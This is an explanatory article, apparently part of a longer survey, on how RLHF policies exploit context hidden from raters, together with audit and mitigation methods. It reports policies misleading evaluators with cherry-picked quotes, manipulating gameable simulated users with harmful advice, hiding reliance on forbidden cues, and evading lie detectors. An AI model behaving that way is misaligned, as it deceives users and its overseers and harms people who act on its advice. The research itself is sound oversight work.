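They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but switched to Llama 3.1, had the model reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%.

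With the new model and the original shortened and missing passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passages accounted for most of the gain. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the reward hacking in the original setup. The critique's summary goes too far in attributing the hacking entirely to the missing text. The critique also covers only one of the three settings and doesn't repeat the human evaluation.

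The general reward model was trained on judgments from people who wrote their own prompts and could see everything in them. Putting the passage in the prompt probably made the model's input more like what those people saw, so the improvement need not conflict with the earlier argument that extra text does not help a reward model predict raters' labels.

In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose. They wanted to simulate people who don't have time to check a long text, and they point out that shortened inputs are common in RLHF software. This is reasonable to study, but a hurried rater is still better off than a reward model without the passage, because the rater can at least look up a suspicious quote.

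The programming results are more reliable. About 30% of the problem descriptions were cut off, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect. The reward was also designed to resemble the evaluators, who mostly relied on a few simple tests. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

### Users who like bad advice

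Other experiments train models on ratings from users simulated by language models. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that a policy can learn to manipulate the users who reward it for doing so, even if they are a very small minority.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to responses that would harm them or that flattered their political views. In one example, a trained model told an aspiring fashion model who wanted to smoke to stay thin, "Go for it!", but suggested that a stressed parent who asked about smoking talk to a healthcare provider.

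Larger models weren't consistently safer. When the policy acted as a life coach and its prompt described the user's weaknesses, larger models exploited gameable users less (the correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84) and still often earned high ratings with much safer responses. They exploited these users more when giving general advice (+0.81) or discussing politics (+0.72), where they had to infer what users wanted from how the users wrote.

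The simulated user based its rating on the whole conversation, so no text was missing. But a satisfied user can't yet see the advice's later effects. Someone may rate advice to start smoking years before it damages their health, and a developer can't show anyone that damage at the time of the rating.

### Telling three causes apart

When a bad answer gets a high score, the evidence against it may have been missing from the raters' view, as with a cherry-picked quote. It may have been on the screen, but the raters did not read it. Or the raters would have rejected the answer, and the reward model predicted their judgment wrongly. The score looks the same in each case, but different evidence identifies each cause:

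| Cause | Evidence that identifies it |
|---|---|
| Context missing from the view | Raters still approve the answer when they have plenty of time, but reject it once they receive the missing context |
| Context shown but not read | Raters reject the answer when they have more time or someone points out the relevant passage, with no new material |
| Error of the reward model | Raters reject the answer under the original conditions, although the reward model scored it highly |

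Suppose a reward model gives high scores to 100 answers that experts know are wrong. Raters working under the original conditions reject 30 of them, so the reward model misjudged those. A new group sees the same material without a time limit and rejects 25 of the other 70. A third group also receives the context hidden from the first two groups and rejects 35 of the remaining 45. Recognizing the last 10 as wrong may require expertise that the raters don't have.

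The developer should also include correct answers, because people with more time or more text may just be stricter overall. Some misjudgments will also have more than one cause. A reward model may misjudge an answer that raters could have rejected at a glance, even though the hidden context contains further evidence against it.

Wen and colleagues' reading experiment combined several of these problems. The reward model did not see the passage. But human approval also rose, which would be unlikely if training had only exploited quirks of the reward model. The human evaluators had the passage but only three minutes, and reading it at a typical speed would take about 15. People without a time limit had established the correct answers, so the evaluators probably made many of their mistakes because they had not read all of the text. Giving the trained model's arguments to evaluators with unlimited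 time would test this.

A user who sees only the travel agent's final message is missing the evidence needed to judge the booking. A reviewer who has the full log and still approves the booking probably didn't read the relevant step.

Ignoring part of the input is a prediction error for a reward model only if that text affected the raters' verdicts. If the raters skipped it too, the reward model may be predicting their verdicts perfectly.

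The cause matters for the remedy, because collecting more labels under the same conditions corrects only the reward model's own errors.

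## Auditing the hidden context and widening the view

To learn how often a policy benefits from hidden context, a developer needs people to look at that context. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Write down every field in the raters' view.
2. Check automatically that the reward model receives exactly those fields.
3. Measure how well the reward model agrees with raters on held-out labels.
4. Run full-view audits at successive checkpoints (saved versions of the policy). In these audits, reviewers judge a sample of answers with the hidden context in front of them.
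5. Decide what to add to the view, if anything.

### Checking the reward model's input

The list of fields should include anything that could affect a rater's verdict, such as the instructions, a link the rater can open, or the second answer in a comparison. The developer should record any field that the reward model can't receive, such as the second answer, because missing fields limit how well the model can predict the labels.

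Testing the exact text that reaches the reward model is safer than only reading the code that builds it, because text can go missing or slip in when the system runs. One way is to put a different nonsense word into every field, including the hidden ones, and search the input for those words. The input should contain all the nonsense words from the visible fields and none from the hidden ones. A nonsense word at the end of the longest visible field also shows whether the software cuts long inputs short.

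The developer can also rewrite the hidden text and score the same answer again. If the score changes by more than numerical noise, the reward model is seeing hidden text. The tests need to cover every type of task, since Anthropic's accidental exposure of the policy's reasoning affected only three types. OpenAI scans automatically for exposed reasoning.

The target for agreement on held-out labels should be higher than the rate at which raters agree with each other. Suppose that in every pair, 85% of raters would prefer the same answer. Two raters then agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of pairs, while a perfect reward model agrees with a single rater on 85%, so a reward model that scores 75% still has room to improve. If agreement is poor, the raters may have used information that the reward model didn't receive, and the developer should fix that before widening the raters' or the reward model's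 view. Some of the held-out answers should come from the current policy, because older ones won't show its newest behaviors.

### An audit at two checkpoints

In a hypothetical audit, a policy answers questions with quotes from long documents. The developer samples 200 rater-approved answers from an early checkpoint and 200 from a later one, using the same mix of questions. Reviewers read the documents and decide which answers are misleading, without knowing which checkpoint an answer came from.

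| | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that raters approve | 80% | 88% |
| Misleading answers among 200 approved ones | 30 (15%) | 60 (30%) |
| Approved and sound, as a share of all answers | 68% | 61.6% |
| Approved but misleading, as a share of all answers | 12% | 26.4% |

The 15% has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200), or about 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence. The third row is the approval rate times the share of approved answers that are sound, which is 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% for the early checkpoint and 0.88 × 0.70 = 61.6% for the later one.

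Approval rose by 8 points, and the reward model's average score also rose because the model predicts approval. But the share of answers that were both approved and sound fell from 68% to about 62%. Someone who watched only the score would have kept training. Lang and colleagues call this pattern deceptive inflation.

The share of approved answers that were misleading rose by 15 points, give or take 8, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in sound answers is less certain, at 6.4 points, give or take about 7. Auditing 400 answers at each checkpoint would reduce that margin to about 5 points. The developer should also audit some rejected answers, since raters may be rejecting good answers that look bad on their screen.

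Given these results, a sensible next step would be to return to the early checkpoint and sort the 60 misleading answers by what would have exposed them. Suppose the paragraph around the quote would have exposed 35, another part of the document 15, and only outside sources the other 10. If raters saw the surrounding paragraph and caught all 35 without rejecting any sound answers, 25 of the remaining 165 approved answers (15%) would be misleading. Before paying for thousands of new labels, the developer can show new raters the surrounding paragraph for these 60 answers and for some sound ones, and see how many of each they reject.

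### Showing the raters more

The most direct way to widen the view is to give raters and the reward model the same extra material and collect new labels. The developer can't simply reuse the old labels, because the raters who gave them hadn't seen that material.

The main drawback of showing raters the missing material is the extra reading time. GopherCite's reward model was trained on about 33,000 comparisons, and three more minutes on each would add about 1,650 hours of work. If the material is too long for raters to read, an AI assistant can look for the relevant part, much as debaters and critics do.

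In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people fact-checking AI outputs. An AI assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its explanation, confidence and verdict. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

A larger project had less encouraging results. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks from eight datasets. With the kinds of assistance tested, raters corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose.

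Help from an assistant can make raters' labels more accurate on average but less accurate where the assistant is wrong. Suppose a hypothetical assistant is wrong about 20 of 100 answers. Without its help, raters judge 70 answers correctly, including 12 of those 20. With its help, they judge 78 correctly, but only 5 of those 20. If the assistant and the policy share blind spots, training will then reward the policy for mistakes the raters would have caught on their own.

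The two projects also got different results from combining human and AI ratings. Jain and colleagues got better results by combining them according to the AI's confidence than by using either alone. The combinations Shi and colleagues tried were, on average, only slightly better than the better of the two sources. Shi and colleagues covered more kinds of task, so the gain Jain and colleagues found may be partly specific to fact-checking.

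Another full-view audit will show whether widening the raters' view has worked. If it has, misleading answers should make up a smaller share of approved answers, and raters should not reject many more sound answers than before. The method fails if raters skip the new material, which is more likely when there is more text on the screen.

### Adding one verified fact for the reward model

Sometimes a program can check a single important fact, such as whether a document later retracts a quoted sentence. Giving that fact only to the reward model takes far less work than relabelling. But if the raters never saw such facts, there is no obvious reason why a reward model trained on their ratings would use them.

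*Truthful or Fabricated?* gets around this by writing the fact into the answer as if the policy had admitted it. Reward models have already learned to score admissions, so the researchers could use two existing reward models without collecting new rater labels.

They tested the idea on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in two settings, each with a cue that the model was told to ignore:

- In "Math Book", the model solved multiple-choice algebra problems. Its prompt included a collection of problems and solutions, among them the solution to the problem at hand, and an instruction not to use the solutions.
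- In "BiasQA", the model chose between a male and a female pronoun to complete a sentence about someone with a stated profession, such as a dental assistant. The instruction was not to rely on gender stereotypes about professions.

To test whether the cue affected the model's answers, the researchers replaced the solution with an unrelated one, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". In Math Book, the model was right 74.7% of the time with the real solution in its prompt and 57.7% without it. The model was clearly using the solution, but only 2.2% of its answers mentioned this.

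The reward model provided little incentive to acknowledge using the solutions more often. When the prompt prohibited using them, correct answers that acknowledged doing so got lower scores, while correct answers that did not mention it still scored highly. When the larger reward model was used to select the best of 16 answers, accuracy rose to 93.3% and acknowledgements fell to 1.2%.

Cheating doesn't explain all of that rise in accuracy. Best-of-16 helped slightly more when the solution was missing, which reduced the advantage of having it from 17.0 to 15.1 points. BiasQA gives stronger evidence that the reward model encouraged use of the cue. Selection raised the share of stereotyped answers from 56.9% to 73.1% when the profession was present and barely changed it otherwise. Acknowledgements also rose, from 22.9% to 32.6%, although the language model used to count them often flagged acknowledgements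 that weren't there.

The researchers addressed this with a causal test, in which they ran the model again without the cue and compared its two answers. If the answer changed, they added a sentence such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK" to the original response before scoring it. A stricter version added the sentence only if the original answer was the one the cue suggested and the new answer was not.

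| Answers and reward model input | Math Book: correct | BiasQA: stereotyped |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no cue | 57.7% | 49.0% |
| One answer, with cue | 74.7% | 56.9% |
| Best of 16, no cue | 78.2% | 50.0% |
| Best of 16, with cue | 93.3% | 73.1% |
| Best of 16, with cue and the basic test | 92.0% | 67.4% |
| Best of 16, with cue and the stricter test | 87.4% | 58.0% |

If the test worked perfectly, the last row would match the results for best-of-16 without the cue. The stricter version closed 39% of the gap to those results in Math Book and 65% in BiasQA, compared with 9% and 25% for the basic version. The chosen answers acknowledged the cue about as often as before, so the reward model was mostly choosing answers that depended less on it.

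The researchers also trained the model on the reward models' preferences and measured the share of explanations that hid the cue's influence. In BiasQA, when they took the majority of 16 answers, training with the larger reward model raised this share from 12.7% to 26.0%. With the basic test, it was 11.1% after training. Across both versions, the test lowered the share in 14 of 16 comparisons. The two exceptions were on Math Book with the larger reward model, where the share rose from 24.8% to 29.1% with the basic test and to 25.6% with the stricter one.

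Random variation probably explains some of the weakness. A model that chose between two pronouns at random, with equal probability, would change its answer half the time even if the profession had no influence. Running the model several times without the cue would make the test more reliable, but would take more computation than the basic test, which requires one extra answer for every answer scored.

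This approach works only when developers know which cue to test and can remove it cleanly. They should also check that raters who read the added sentence would change their verdicts in the same direction as the reward model.

### Modelling what raters believe

Instead of changing what anyone sees, a developer can try to correct for the raters' mistaken beliefs. In the model that Lang and colleagues use, a rater who sees observation o values it at

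Σ_s B(s | o) G(s)

which is the average true value G of the possible runs, weighted by the rater's beliefs B. If B is known, the developer can look for a function G whose averages explain the raters' choices.

Several functions may fit the choices equally well. Adding a function G′ to G leaves every choice unchanged if Σ_s B(s | o) G′(s) = 0 for every observation o. The ambiguity is the set of all such G′ that could arise from rewards for individual steps. If this set contains only the zero function, unlimited comparisons determine G up to a constant.

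In the CUDA example, a successful installation is worth 11 points and leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose a rater who sees this log thinks the two runs are equally likely. The average value of the runs is 11, but it would also be 11 if the run without suppression were worth 0 and the run with suppression were worth 22. No comparison of logs can rule out this second set of values, and a policy trained on it would learn to suppress errors.

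The researchers tested the correction on simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly:

| Situation | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that accounts for beliefs | Did accounting for beliefs give the best policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Hides errors | Hides errors | No |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Installs and logs errors | Stops after the driver | Yes |
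| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 90% trust | Skips NumPy | Installs with the default log | Yes |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 10% trust | Installs with the verbose log | Installs with the default log | Yes |

It restored the best policy in three of the four cases. The NumPy example had no ambiguity, so the theory predicts both successes there. Both CUDA cases were ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attribute the one success there to luck. They also constructed a case in which a function that explains all the choices leads to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF.

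Real developers would have only an estimate of B. The researchers proved that, when there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in B causes an error in G that is at most proportional to it. But the multiplier can be very large if the raters' beliefs barely distinguish between some sets of values, so even a small error in B can cause a large error in G.

Lang and Forré use beliefs about features instead of complete runs. Their example is code that may contain a security vulnerability. If raters never notice a vulnerability in the samples they judge, their feedback is equally consistent with rewarding vulnerabilities and with penalizing them.

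A developer can learn how much raters penalize a vulnerability by adding one sample in which they notice it. Suppose a rater gives 1 point to valid code whose vulnerability they missed, and −4 points to similar code whose vulnerability they saw. Validity is then worth 1 point and a vulnerability −5. If the developer knows that the rater missed the flaw in the first sample, they can work out that it deserved −4 too. A labelling set should therefore include some cases where raters can see the kinds of problems they usually miss.

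Lang and Forré also suggest a way to apply this idea to a large language model. The developer trains a simple reward function on the model's internal representations of only what the raters saw, then uses the same function to score complete runs. The reward model's view therefore matches the raters' view only while it learns from their labels. For example, it might learn from visible contradictions that raters dislike them, then penalize contradictions in parts of a document that no rater saw.

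This version assumes that the language model understands the visible text no better than the raters do. Otherwise, its internal representation might include a flaw that the raters missed, and the reward function would learn that the flaw earns approval. For such cases, Lang and Forré propose prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator or using an earlier, less capable version of it during training. They have not tested any of these proposals. A reward model that learned from short excerpts may also perform badly when it suddenly receives a long document.

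Estimating raters' beliefs adds work to labelling. Raters could, for example, say how likely they think it is that an agent hid an error, but their answers may vary a lot. Predicting more labels from the same partial view would not validate the result, because every function still consistent with the earlier labels predicts the new ones equally well. To validate it, the developer needs some labels from people with the full view.

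### Mixing cheap and expensive labels

Full-view labels can also help train the reward model. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few of them with many cheap partial-view labels, and Mallen and Belrose (2024) offer some guidance on the proportions in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*.

They trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to answer questions with two possible labels. The model trained first on cheap labels produced by a much smaller model, then on expensive labels, which were correct. They assumed that a cheap label cost a tenth as much as an expensive one.

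| Budget, in units | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100% | 60% |
| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Buying only cheap labels worked best with a small budget, a mixture worked best with a medium one, and buying only expensive labels worked best with a large one. Larger models seemed to need fewer expensive labels.

These proportions may not carry over to raters with a restricted view. A policy can learn to exploit what such raters can't see, and buying more of their labels doesn't prevent this. The experiments also used a fixed set of questions, with no policy adapting to the labels. They are stronger evidence that mixing can be worthwhile than they are for how many full-view labels to buy.

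The reward model also needs an input that tells it which view each rater had. Suppose all partial-view raters approve answers with contradicted quotes, all full-view raters reject them, and full-view raters provide 10% of the labels. Without this input, the reward model will learn to predict 90% approval for these answers. If its input includes the full document and a field for the type of view, it can learn to predict 100% approval from partial-view raters and 0% from full-view raters. The developer then sets the field to "full view" when scoring new answers.

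A lie detector can help select which answers get an expensive label. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used a simple classifier that flags possible lies from a model's internal activity. They sent flagged answers to an expensive labeller and the rest to a cheap one, both simulated. The cheap labeller preferred an unflagged lie to the truth about 73% of the time, while the expensive one preferred a flagged lie about 12% of the time.

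When the detector caught 99% of lies in the labelling data, 34% of the trained policy's answers were undetected lies for a model with 1 billion parameters, compared with 14% for one with 405 billion. The trend is promising, but 14% is still high. Cundy and Gleave (2025) point out in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that the policy still has an incentive to lie in ways the detector misses, and that the result depends on the detector's accuracy, how widely the policy explores, and how close training keeps the policy to its starting point.

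The savings also depend on the detector's training data. For most models, a detector trained on the same kind of data wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of truthful answers when it caught 90% of lies. When trained on a different dataset, it wrongly flagged more than 30% for the Qwen models. Those truthful answers would go to expensive labellers unnecessarily.

Hollinsworth and colleagues studied only lies that contradict the text in the conversation. Such a detector may well miss a misleading quote if the policy misread the document and did not represent its answer as false. The developer should therefore assign some expensive labels to randomly chosen answers and keep a separate random sample for audits, which it never trains on.

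### Rating advice after its consequences

Some of the information that raters need doesn't exist yet when the policy answers. A shopper may be happy with a chatbot's recommendation until the television arrives and turns out to lack the resolution they wanted. A developer can wait for such outcomes before collecting ratings, or simulate the outcomes.

In the main task of *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot could see the features of three products, but a simulated customer could not. The customer had a requirement, asked questions and decided whether to buy something. For ordinary RLHF, a language model playing the customer immediately compared the chatbot's service with the service in another interaction. For hindsight feedback, the model was told whether the purchase met the requirement before comparing them.

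The simulated outcome must not depend on the chatbot's claims. If the simulator used the conversation as input and treated a false claim about 8K resolution as true, the customer would appear to receive an 8K television, and the chatbot would be rewarded for lying. Liang and colleagues therefore base the outcome on information that the chatbot's answer can't change. The simulator can still be wrong, but the chatbot can't raise its reward by feeding the simulator false information.

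They then tested two chatbots with 200 people. Both chatbots were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and all their training feedback had come from simulated customers.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
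| Share of purchases that buyers regretted | 64% | 23% |

A purchase that didn't meet the requirement was worth −1, and buying nothing was worth 0. A suitable purchase was worth up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable option. People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots until they learned what they had bought, so immediate ratings would have shown almost none of the difference.

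The experiment used ten shopping scenarios with ready-made replies and outcomes that were easy to check. People who didn't buy anything received no further information, so a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase could still get a high rating. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that simulation is harder when consequences depend on many later decisions.

Waiting for real outcomes avoids errors in the simulator, but it takes longer and exposes people to bad advice. Waiting is practical for advice about a television that arrives next week, but much less so for advice about smoking. Developers who use simulation should compare its predictions with real outcomes where they can, especially for the kinds of advice that the policy gives more often after training.
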